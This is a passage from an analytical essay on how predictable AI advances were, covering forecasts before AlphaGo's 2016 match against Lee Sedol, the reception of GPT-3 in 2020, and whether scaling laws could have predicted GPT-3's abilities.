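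Taken literally, Lee's prediction of "5–0 or 4–1" means winning about nine games in ten. A player with that chance in every game loses a five-game match less than 1% of the time. Lee probably wasn't that certain, because competitors have reasons to sound confident, and a predicted score is a best guess that leaves out doubt about the opponent's strength.

Others were more cautious. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions on the day of the announcement. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the optimists of 2014, said he would bet on the human, but that AlphaGo could be good enough within a year or two. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, had heard more about the program than most and gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind said the team would be "very disappointed if we lose".

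DeepMind's own estimate is hard to establish. Its press document lists questions that journalists might ask, one of which contains a passing reference to the company expecting a 50:50 chance. Nobody at DeepMind is quoted as saying so, and the company had little reason to call the match one-sided if it wanted a large audience.

### Why the Fan Hui games misled strong players

The professionals were probably right about the program they had studied. Just before the match, the AI researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud wrote in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would not have beaten Lee. But the engineers also maintained that the new version was much stronger. Only they could test it, so everyone else had to guess how much a program could improve in five months. Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that DeepMind's optimism "could thus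 prove reliable".

Human careers and the history of computer chess were both poor guides to how quickly AlphaGo would improve. No second-dan professional reaches Lee's level in five months. Schaeffer pointed out that eight years passed between chess computers beginning to beat grandmasters regularly and Deep Blue beating Kasparov, which suggested that a program would need years to go from beating a professional to beating a champion.

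The 5–0 result also showed that AlphaGo was better than Fan Hui, but not by how much. AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so once ahead it could give up points for safety, and a professional might read those moves as weakness. Kang saw what he called huge mistakes in standard sequences. Some of them may have been real mistakes, but an observer couldn't easily tell.

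Uberdude (2016) started a poll on the forum Life in 19x19, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, and Go players in the discussion tried to work out the odds from ratings. One member reported that a rating site gave Fan Hui a 3% chance of beating Lee in a single game. Another read off a chart in DeepMind's paper that AlphaGo was about 250 Elo points above Fan Hui. Together, these figures imply that the October version of AlphaGo was roughly 350 points below Lee, with about a 12% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match.

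To have a 65% chance of winning the match, AlphaGo needed about a 58% chance in each game, which meant a rating about 55 points above Lee's. It therefore had to gain about 400 points, or almost two amateur dan, between October and March. Uberdude guessed that the program had risen from around three dan in February 2015 to at least eight dan in October. If so, it had gained five dan in eight months, and gaining two more in the next five months would have been a slowdown. The February figure was second-hand and the calculation mixes two rating lists, but it shows that a careful outsider could have taken AlphaGo seriously without inside information.

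DeepMind's choice of date was another clue. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, one participant asked why the company would schedule the match for March and offer a $1 million prize if it expected to lose. Lee Changho similarly inferred that Google must have seen some chance of winning, but he still predicted that Lee Sedol would win. The inference was reasonable but not conclusive, because a defeat would also have brought DeepMind publicity, and Google could easily afford the prize.

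### Forecasts on the eve of the match

Crowds on the forecasting platforms favoured AlphaGo. On 8 March the crowd forecast of an AlphaGo win was 65% on Good Judgment Open, roughly where it had been since early February, and 64% on Metaculus, where it had been similarly stable. Under these forecasts, AlphaGo's victory had a surprisal of only 0.6 bits.

The page for Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) now shows a final crowd forecast of 98%, but that figure dates from after AlphaGo had won the first two games, on 9 and 10 March. The question stayed open until 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game was due to start, according to the schedule that Hassabis (2016) posted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo then needed one win from the remaining three games, so even someone who thought the two sides equal should have given it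 an 87.5% chance of winning the match. The page also lists 571 forecasters and 1,224 forecasts, but those totals cover the whole time the question was open, and some of the forecasters may have joined only after play began.

Go players, by contrast, mostly favoured Lee. In the forum poll, 80 of the 113 votes are now for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". Some of these votes were cast after the match began. Just after the first game, Uberdude counted 17 votes for AlphaGo and 28 for a 5–0 win by Lee, which Lee's loss in that game had ruled out. If few of the other votes were late, about one voter in six backed AlphaGo before the match.

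Shortly before the match, forum members reported that BitBet, a site for bets in bitcoin, was offering even odds, which implies about a 50% chance of AlphaGo winning. But one member warned that the site had a shady reputation and seemed to have suspended payouts, so some people who disagreed with the odds will have stayed away. Uberdude offered other members a £10 bet on Lee at even odds.

CutFirstThinkLater, a forum member living in Korea, thought that Lee was slightly more likely to win but would rather have bet on AlphaGo to win 5–0. The member argued that the professionals were judging from the Fan Hui games and older programs, and didn't seem to understand how AlphaGo worked. The member also thought a close match was unlikely. Top players are similar in strength because they are all near a human limit, but there was no reason for a machine to stop at the same level, so AlphaGo would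 probably be either clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee.

Some forecasts on Good Judgment Open were far from the crowd's. In February a superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, put AlphaGo's chances at 10%, then lowered them to 5%. This forecaster relied on a professional who had argued, in commentary on the Fan Hui games, that AlphaGo mistimed its moves and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. A second superforecaster gave 8%. When asked on the site about a bet at odds that were very attractive if 8% was right, this person called it a "no-brainer" but declined it, adding that the site was technically a game and that 8% was partly a way of playing it. Differing from the crowd can help a forecaster climb a leaderboard, so the 8% may overstate how doubtful this person was.

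| Forecast | Date in 2016 | Chance for AlphaGo | Surprisal of its win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 8 March | 65% | 0.6 bits |
| Metaculus crowd | eve of the match | 64% | 0.6 bits |
| BitBet | shortly before the match | about 50% | 1 bit |
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | 50% | 1 bit |
| One superforecaster | February | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Another superforecaster | February | 5% | 4.3 bits |

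### The game Lee won

AlphaGo won the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. Opinion had turned before the third game. In a memo written at the University of British Columbia with the score at 2–0, Lynn described the shock among Go players, whose leading professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post also written between the second and third games, asked whether Lee had a chance of winning any of the remaining games.

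Metaculus asked *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and 73 forecasters together gave him a 25% chance. The page no longer shows when the question opened, but three games remained only between the end of the second game on 10 March and the end of the third on 12 March. The 25% therefore dates from after AlphaGo's second win and before its third. A constant forecast of about 23% would have earned the crowd's score of −109.3, so the forecast probably didn't change much while the question was open.

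Lee won the fourth game on 13 March. By these crowd forecasts, that win carried 2 bits of surprise, about three times as much as his defeat in the match. A 25% chance of winning at least one of three games implies roughly 9% for each, so a forecaster who kept to that rate after the third game would have given him only about a 17% chance of winning at least one of the last two.

Two games had changed people's minds a great deal. If everyone had believed before the match that AlphaGo had a fixed 58% chance of winning each game, they would still have given Lee about an 80% chance of winning at least one of the last three. But the 65% forecast for the match more likely combined two possibilities, that AlphaGo was still well short of Lee's level and that it had passed him. AlphaGo's two wins made the first much less plausible and left the possibility that it might be unbeatable. The forecasters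 had good reason to move towards that view and moved somewhat too far, although one win in three games is weak evidence against a 25% forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky left a record of the same shift. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discussed the idea that truly superhuman play might look like an even game to human experts until the machine won. He wrote the essay after the second game and posted it during the third. After the fourth, he left the essay up but added a note that the way AlphaGo lost had "at least partially invalidated" it.

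### The remembered 20%

Yudkowsky's memory of the period before the match was later disputed. In September 2021, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra debated in an online chat how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed. He said he had bet with them and changed his mind afterwards. He used AlphaGo as an example of how badly good forecasters can fail to anticipate a jump in AI.

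The transcript appeared on 25 November 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021). A reader then checked the two platforms, found 65% and 64%, and proposed marking the statement as false. The reader added that much of Yudkowsky's argument depended on AlphaGo having been surprising, and that his evidence for the surprise seemed to be a mistaken memory. If the superforecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky wrong, that was a reason to trust them more and him less.

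Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, whereas anyone could forecast on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. He linked to the comments by the superforecaster at 5–10% and thought he might have read them at the time, though he called this a "potentially false memory". He said that he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same, so he would be surprised if his memory were that bad. The reader accepted that he might have had a subgroup in mind. A chart of the Metaculus forecasts showed a cluster at 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters had given a higher probability.

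An older statement supports part of Yudkowsky's account. On 17 January 2017 he commented on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo. He wrote that in both he had been "betting with the GJP superforecasters", meaning those identified by the Good Judgment Project, a research programme. This too is a retrospective claim, but he made it ten months after the match and was admitting a loss. So he already believed before 2021 that superforecasters had favoured Lee, though he didn't mention the 20% figure in the comment.

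The rest can't be checked from the public pages. Good Judgment Open shows one forecast for the whole crowd and none for superforecasters alone. Two superforecasters were well below 20%, but they were picked out because they were outliers, so their forecasts are weak evidence of the group's average. The odds of Yudkowsky's bet would be some evidence of his own belief, but he gave neither the odds nor the date. His statement may be accurate for the superforecasters he was reading, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that forecasters in general thought AlphaGo would probably lose, which is wrong.

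At 20%, AlphaGo's victory has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, nearly four times the 0.6 bits that the crowd forecasts imply. Hindsight bias would have led Yudkowsky to remember AlphaGo's chances as higher than they were. His error, if it was one, is closer to the reversed bias that Ofir and Mazursky reported, and losing thousands of dollars can make an outcome memorable. The 20% figure also suited his side of the argument with Christiano. Earlier in 2021, Scott Alexander had written on Astral Codex Ten that people thought it "moderately likely" that AlphaGo would beat Lee, which fits the record well, but he was discussing Metaculus forecasts at the time.

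Another reader defended Yudkowsky's larger point, arguing that forecasters had made a big update and that it hardly mattered if he had attached it to the wrong match. Metaculus forecasters did make a big update in January, going from 30% to 90% on a question about a win over any professional in 2016. A win over Lee in March would have counted, so anyone who gave that question 30% should have given a win over Lee at most 30%. After the announcement, the crowd gave AlphaGo 64% against Lee.

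On those figures, a win over Lee would have carried at least 1.7 bits of surprise in early January and 0.6 bits on the eve of the match. At least 1.1 bits had therefore gone before the match began, and probably much more, because few people in early January can have thought a win over Lee within three months as likely as a win over any professional within a year. The defender was right that the date makes little difference to whether AlphaGo was a jump, but it does affect the charge against the forecasters, because by March most of them had taken the January news into account and expected AlphaGo to win.

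## What was forecast for GPT-3, and how it was received in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented it on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion, and the largest comparable model before GPT-3, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2 on a much larger scale.

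The paper was mainly about few-shot learning. Researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters don't change, so the same model can translate a sentence and then answer a quiz question.

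On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 71.2% right this way. The best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory scored 60.5%, and one that could look things up scored 68%. GPT-3 also added pairs of two-digit numbers without a mistake. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of these sums right. People also read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. When the machine was GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

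Other results were weaker. On Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 36.6%. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right, and no version of it could correct a word spelled backwards.

### What forecasters had been asked

Nobody seems to have posted a question about few-shot learning on a forecasting platform, or bet on it publicly, before the GPT-3 paper came out. Searches of Metaculus and forums for 2019 and early 2020 found no question comparable to those on Go, though an obscure one may exist. So there is no forecast probability from which to calculate, in bits, how surprising GPT-3 was.

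Forecasters were too optimistic about language models. Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) asked whether one model would average 90% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. When the question closed at the end of December 2019, the combined forecast of 74 people was 85%. No model did, an outcome that carried 2.7 bits of surprise given that forecast. A constant forecast of about 79% would have earned the same score as the crowd, so the optimism was not a last-minute swing. GPT-3 appeared less than four weeks after the deadline and, with only a few examples per task, also fell well short of 90%.

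Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) concerned a training run of roughly 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of 2019. In March of that year, 68 forecasters gave it a 70% chance, but it didn't happen. Even GPT-3, which came out five months after the deadline, used only about half that many operations in training (3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations).

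Participants at a forecasting workshop on AI computing power, held around the same time, expected very large training runs, but they had systems other than language models in mind. One pointed out that models trained on fixed data were usually far cheaper to train than agents that learn by trial and error, such as the programs then mastering video games. Another gave GPT-2 as an example of a project that had needed a lot of data rather than a lot of computing. They had little reason to expect that the next famous large training run would be for a language model.

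*Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026* (Barnett, 2020), posted on 22 February 2020, asked about a model almost 6,000 times the size of Turing-NLG. The page now shows a 90% forecast and a "yes" resolution from March 2022. The 90% is the final figure, so it isn't evidence of what forecasters thought in the three months before GPT-3. The question was also about size, and a forecaster could have been sure that models would grow without any idea of what they would be able to do.

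Some researchers doubted that making language models larger would keep improving them. Brown and colleagues quote a recent paper in which researchers noted that doubling the size of the best language model had improved its score by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 percentage points without any examples and by 18 with them. That result counts against their evidence, but their conclusion was an opinion about where research should go, with no number or date, so someone could still hold it after seeing GPT-3's scores.

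Few-shot learning was missing from the forecasts largely because nobody had thought to predict it. For decades people had wanted a computer to beat a Go champion, and everyone knew what a win would look like. To write a question about few-shot learning in 2019, a forecaster would have had to think of a model that learns tasks from its prompt, pick a test and choose a passing score. GPT-2 had already attempted tasks from a prompt alone, and its larger versions did better. But it answered only 4% of Natural Questions correctly, and fine-tuning worked so much better that few people had a reason to ask how good prompting could get.

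The lack of a question about few-shot learning is therefore weak evidence that it surprised people. They may have thought it unlikely, never thought about it, or expected it and found it too dull to ask about.

### One set of predictions from March 2019

A LessWrong user made predictions about "GPT-3" by name on 21 March 2019, about five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and fourteen months before the GPT-3 paper came out. The user graded the predictions after the paper's release.

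| Question | Guess in March 2019 | The user's own mark |
|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | True |
| Will OpenAI create and advertise it? | Not publicly known until 2021; other companies may release open versions first | False |
| What data will it learn from? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | True for text, false for pictures |
| What will it be able to do? | Translate, make pictures from text and text from pictures, at 70% of human performance | False for pictures |
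| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | True |
| How much computing for training? | "No idea" | None |

The guess about size is the most impressive, since its lower end was 67 times the size of GPT-2. The mark for data is a little generous, since OpenAI's main source of text was 570 GB after filtering, but the guess was close. The user didn't mark the figure of 70% of human performance for translation, and its meaning is unclear.

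The user, an attentive outsider, foresaw the date and size of GPT-3 but did worst on its abilities. Nothing on the list resembles learning a task from examples in the prompt, which was what the paper was about. Another reader commented that the user had been too specific about how OpenAI would go about it, and that it would have been better to predict results that many approaches could produce, such as articles as good as a person's or a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Both predictions would have come roughly true.

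### The "disappointing paper"

OpenAI released the paper with little publicity. Within days, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who worked in machine learning and had experimented a great deal with GPT-2, wrote a review that appeared on LessWrong as *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had arguably been a real advance, because people didn't yet know what a model of that size could do. Several groups had since built larger models, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and OpenAI had now built a larger one still. Nostalgebraist thought the name "GPT-3" would lead people to expect as big an advance as GPT-2 had been.

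The description of the method is right, and Brown and colleagues call their own approach a relatively straightforward scaling-up. But GPT-3 appeared about eight months earlier than the recent trend in model size implied. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in the year to February 2020, and at that pace a model of 175 billion parameters would have arrived around January 2021. This is a rough estimate from two models, but it suggests that someone who knew the trend could still have been surprised by the date.

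Nostalgebraist also argued that the few-shot results were weaker than they looked. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples added little, which is odd if the model is learning from them. The addition test used 50 examples, far more than someone who can add would need to understand the task. The test didn't show whether GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, which would make the examples mostly unnecessary, or was working out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the prompt, which would be a remarkable general ability. Nostalgebraist proposed checking with made-up arithmetic.

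Nostalgebraist was not hostile to language models. The blogger was more impressed by a small experiment in which GPT-3 used invented words correctly in a sentence, and complained that OpenAI had treated it as a minor result. In the comments, nostalgebraist said the biggest surprise in the paper was how large a model had to be before it could do few-shot arithmetic, so this part of the result was worse than the blogger had expected.

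### An accusation of hindsight bias

One commenter asked nostalgebraist what past experience would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. The commenter wrote that without a clear prediction, the review could only be hindsight bias.

Nostalgebraist replied that the real issue was whether few-shot learning was useful, but answered the question anyway. Nostalgebraist would have expected GPT-3 to predict text better, because every larger model had done so, and to make similar gains on other tasks, because GPT-2's scores had risen with size. Fine-tuned models would have stayed well ahead on most tasks. All of this matched the paper. The commenter objected that this amounted to predicting that existing trends would continue for some unknown distance, and that nobody could have said beforehand what the curve for each test would look like.

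Each of them had a point. "I would have predicted" is a retrospective claim, and nostalgebraist pointed to no earlier forecast. But the reasons given for it were all public before GPT-3. OpenAI had reported in 2019 that GPT-2 improved with size, and in January 2020 it had published a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as models grow. That makes the claim more believable than an unsupported claim of foresight.

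The commenter had a stronger case about individual tests. Most of GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but some stayed near zero or chance for all but the largest model. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, only the largest version did convincingly better than guessing. Someone could have correctly predicted steady improvement on average and still been wrong about which abilities would appear and when.

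Other readers described how much the paper had changed their minds. One, who had heard the argument for scaling up language models in this way but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", went from about 60% confident that it could be done to 90%. Another raised their estimate of the chance that scaling existing techniques would lead to superintelligence from below 30% to above 60%, largely because GPT-2 had failed at arithmetic whenever they tried it. A third had expected a model one step beyond GPT-2 and thought OpenAI had delivered roughly that.

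The earlier percentages were recalled from memory, though only days later. If the 60% is accurate, the success of scaling was a 0.7-bit surprise for that reader, about as large as AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was for the crowds, given what they expected on the eve of the match. One commenter thought GPT-3 confirmed a prediction in the GPT-2 paper, and was more excited for that reason, since a theory that has passed a test deserves more trust. Nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 had confirmed a familiar but untested prediction, but still found the paper dull. Much of their disagreement was about whether an expected result can be important.

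### Gwern and the indifferent researchers

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had also spent a lot of time with GPT-2, took the opposite view to nostalgebraist in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern wrote that OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper "to remarkably little interest from researchers", and that most of the limited public discussion was dismissive. Gwern thought the result should have shaken the field, because a simple old design had gained a new ability just from being made larger.

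Gwern's best evidence is the lack of published rivals to GPT-3, which is harder to dismiss than an impression of the mood on Twitter. On 26 October 2020, almost five months after the paper, Gwern noted that no published model of the same type had come near GPT-3, or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG. But a laboratory that took GPT-3 seriously in June would have needed time to raise the money and build a rival, and it might not have announced the project.

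Researchers' indifference to GPT-3 doesn't show that they had expected the result. Some may have said little because they didn't yet know what the model could do. Those who read the paper in May had mostly seen its scores on the usual tests, and few could try the model themselves. Gwern remarked that nothing in those scores would have led anyone to expect the jokes and stories GPT-3 could write.

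Gwern admitted to being surprised. The models published since GPT-2 had led Gwern to think that the benefits of size were starting to level off, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. Yet in the same essay Gwern called it shocking how "unsurprising and easily predicted" everything was "if you listened to the right people", meaning people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had argued in 1998 that AI would speed up once computing power became cheap.

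These statements are compatible, because Moravec predicted a general acceleration and no one predicted GPT-3's particular abilities. But the second statement has the same weakness as picking out the one optimist about Go, because nobody in 2015 could be certain who the right people were. Gwern called them "a few diehard connectionists" whom most of the field had written off, so by this account most AI researchers should have been surprised.

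Gwern also mocked researchers for reacting with "anyway I predicted it all along, how boring". This is a caricature, and Gwern doesn't name anyone who said it, but it shows that people were already accusing each other of false foresight in 2020. Gwern kept editing the essay for years, and one inserted note is dated October 2025, so undated sentences may not reflect what Gwern thought in 2020.

### From July to the best-paper award

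GPT-3 reached a wider public over the summer, when OpenAI gave some outsiders access. By July, people were posting demonstrations online, including some in which GPT-3 wrote simple code for web pages. On 19 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there was far too much hype about GPT-3 and that it still made silly mistakes.

In August the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing about. In one of their tests, a person in a story mixed a little grape juice into cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Their criticism was about how good GPT-3 was, and someone could agree with it and still be surprised that the model did so well.

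The paper's peer reviewers also disagreed. NeurIPS (2020), one of the main conferences on machine learning, published the four anonymous reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* along with the paper. The first reviewer wrote that it was "definitely novel and in my opinion unforeseen" for a very big network to perform language tasks without fine-tuning, and recommended the paper for the best-paper award. The fourth found the improvements "not that surprising", because the model used more data, parameters and computing power. This reviewer saw little scientific insight in the paper and complained about the media attention, but thought it worth accepting for the engineering and the measurements.

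The other two were in between. The second called the few-shot method impressive but pointed out that GPT-2 had already used it. The third couldn't decide whether large models had reached a surprisingly high level of reasoning or whether the tests were too easy.

These remarks are retrospective, but they are useful because the reviewers were specialists who had read the whole paper and, being anonymous, had little to gain from appearing far-sighted. Four people are far too few to represent a field, and the conference didn't choose them to do so. Still, the wide difference between the first and fourth reviewers suggests that GPT-3 was neither an obvious shock nor obviously routine.

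In December the conference gave the paper one of its three best-paper awards. The committee evidently considered the work important, but it may not have been surprised by it. Even the fourth reviewer, who wasn't surprised, had recommended acceptance.

### Who said it in 2020

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made far more people interested in where language models had come from. The opinion that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 predates ChatGPT, so it is not a product of hindsight. In May 2020, nostalgebraist published that opinion, and the fourth reviewer largely shared it later that year. A particular person's claim to have held it in 2020 still needs a dated statement from that person. It is harder to show that someone adopted the view only after ChatGPT, because they may have held it in 2020 without writing it down.

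In 2020, nostalgebraist said that GPT-3's method was old and that its gains continued a trend. That doesn't amount to predicting, before the paper came out, that a language model would learn to add from examples in its prompt. Nostalgebraist also didn't claim to have foreseen a product like ChatGPT, and expected fine-tuning to remain the better way to get a language model to do useful work.

Nostalgebraist later revised part of the review. The blogger had assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot learning as a demonstration, but the company's decision to sell access to GPT-3 showed that it considered few-shot learning a practical way to use a model. Nostalgebraist remained doubtful about the approach, and later wrote that the post "holds up well in hindsight" and that the points the blogger no longer endorsed were relatively unimportant.

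Gwern's change of mind was larger and came earlier. When first interested in AI in 2004, Gwern was highly sceptical of people who thought that intelligence would emerge from enough computing power, but wrote in 2020 that "I was wrong and they were right". That December, Gwern added that almost no researcher had been willing to say on record which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

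## Whether GPT-3's abilities could have been read off the scaling curves

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how well a language model of a given size should predict text. This formula is the best evidence for the claim that GPT-3 was foreseeable, because it was public, precise, and fitted to models no larger than GPT-2.

### What the formula predicted

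When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average surprisal, or negative log probability, of the tokens that do come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers usually measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3 nats, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.7.

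Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. As long as a model had enough data and training, its loss followed a simple rule:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss in nats and N is the number of parameters. The exponent is small, so doubling a model's size cuts its loss by only about 5%. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and 117 to the power of −0.076 is 0.70. The rule therefore predicts a loss about 30% lower, 1.60 nats instead of 2.30.

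That figure assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-3 until it stopped improving, which is a wasteful use of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues recommended stopping at a loss about 10% higher, which would be 1.76 nats for a model of GPT-3's size. Their separate rule for computing power also gives 1.76 nats for the amount OpenAI used. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used a curve from the GPT-3 paper to put GPT-3's final loss at about 1.73 nats. The prediction was right to within about 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had changed the training text in the meantime.

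Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 cut it by only about a quarter. A loss of 2.3 nats is equivalent to choosing the next token from about ten equally likely options, and a loss of 1.73 nats to choosing from between five and six.

The forecast succeeded, but a careful reader in early 2020 who expected the curve to continue could not have been at all sure of it. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end, because no model can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their rules would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, and warned that this figure could be ten times too high or too low. GPT-3 used 3,640, which was within the range where the trend might already have broken down. Kaplan and colleagues also had no solid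 theory of why the rules worked.

### Smooth loss, abrupt skills

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the GPT-3 paper and gave each one 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with 50 solved examples in the prompt. The table compares the results with the loss the size rule predicts and with scores on the TriviaQA general-knowledge test.

| Parameters | Predicted loss (nats) | Three-digit additions right | TriviaQA answers right |
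|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.9 | 0.15% | 7% |
| 350 million | 2.6 | 0.45% | 16% |
| 760 million | 2.4 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 | 0.55% | 32% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.2 | 0.75% | 42% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.1 | 0.9% | 52% |
| 13 billion | 2.0 | 8.4% | 58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.6 | 80.4% | 71% |

Suppose a forecaster had seen the results up to 6.7 billion parameters. A straight line through the first and last of these addition scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives about 1.5% for GPT-3. A power law, the type of curve that works for loss, gives about 4%. GPT-3 scored 80%. On TriviaQA the straight line gives 88%, which is 17 points too high but still a reasonable guide to the actual score.

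Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made this contrast the main theme of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 before moving to the AI company Anthropic. They found similar jumps elsewhere, including in DeepMind's language model Gopher. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. They compared loss to a season's average weather and a single skill to the weather on one day. The average is easier to predict because it smooths out day-to-day variation.

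In an example from Gwern's essay, one model guesses at random whether to call Janelle "he" or "she", and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone who had correctly predicted GPT-3's loss to two decimal places still couldn't have worked out which skills had produced the improvement.

Before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared loss to economic growth, which doesn't show what technologies are behind it. They also listed whether a lower loss would improve performance on relevant language tasks as a question for further research. This contradicts the idea that the people who knew the curves best could read GPT-3's skills off them.

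### Did the marking create the jump?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these abilities appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. For example, the answer to an addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets a four-digit answer right with probability *p*⁴. When *p* rises steadily from 30% to 60% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from about 1% to 13% to 66%.

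Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many digits they would have to change to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they gave the small models more problems, they found that these models did better than chance, which a short test could easily miss. They also went through the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

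Their argument explains much of the jump in the table, but perhaps not all. If every answer had four independent digits, the last four models' scores would imply that they got 29%, 31%, 54% and 95% of digits right. These figures rise much more smoothly than the actual scores of 0.75%, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%, but they still bend sharply after 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is crude, because many answers have only three digits and a mistake in one digit often affects the next. The rise may also look steeper than it was because OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

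Later studies found jumps that a change of scoring doesn't remove. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models differing only in their random starting point were trained on addition, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tasks on which models make little progress until their loss falls below a threshold, even on continuous scores. A forecaster would need to know the threshold in advance, and the obvious way to find it is to train a model that crosses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

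Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were entirely right, their result would not show that GPT-3's arithmetic was foreseeable in 2019. They chose their score after seeing which abilities had jumped. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, writing that a focus on such scores "may be hindsight bias". In 2019 nobody had a curve of wrong digits against model size to extend. In principle, someone could have made one by giving addition problems to the different sizes of GPT-2, but they would have needed to suspect that arithmetic was worth testing.

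They would also have had to convert the per-digit forecast back into a forecast of fully correct answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is of little use. That step magnifies small errors. If a forecaster predicts that a model will get 85% of digits right and it actually gets 95%, the forecast is that 52% of four-digit answers will be correct, while the result is 81%.

### How well prediction works now

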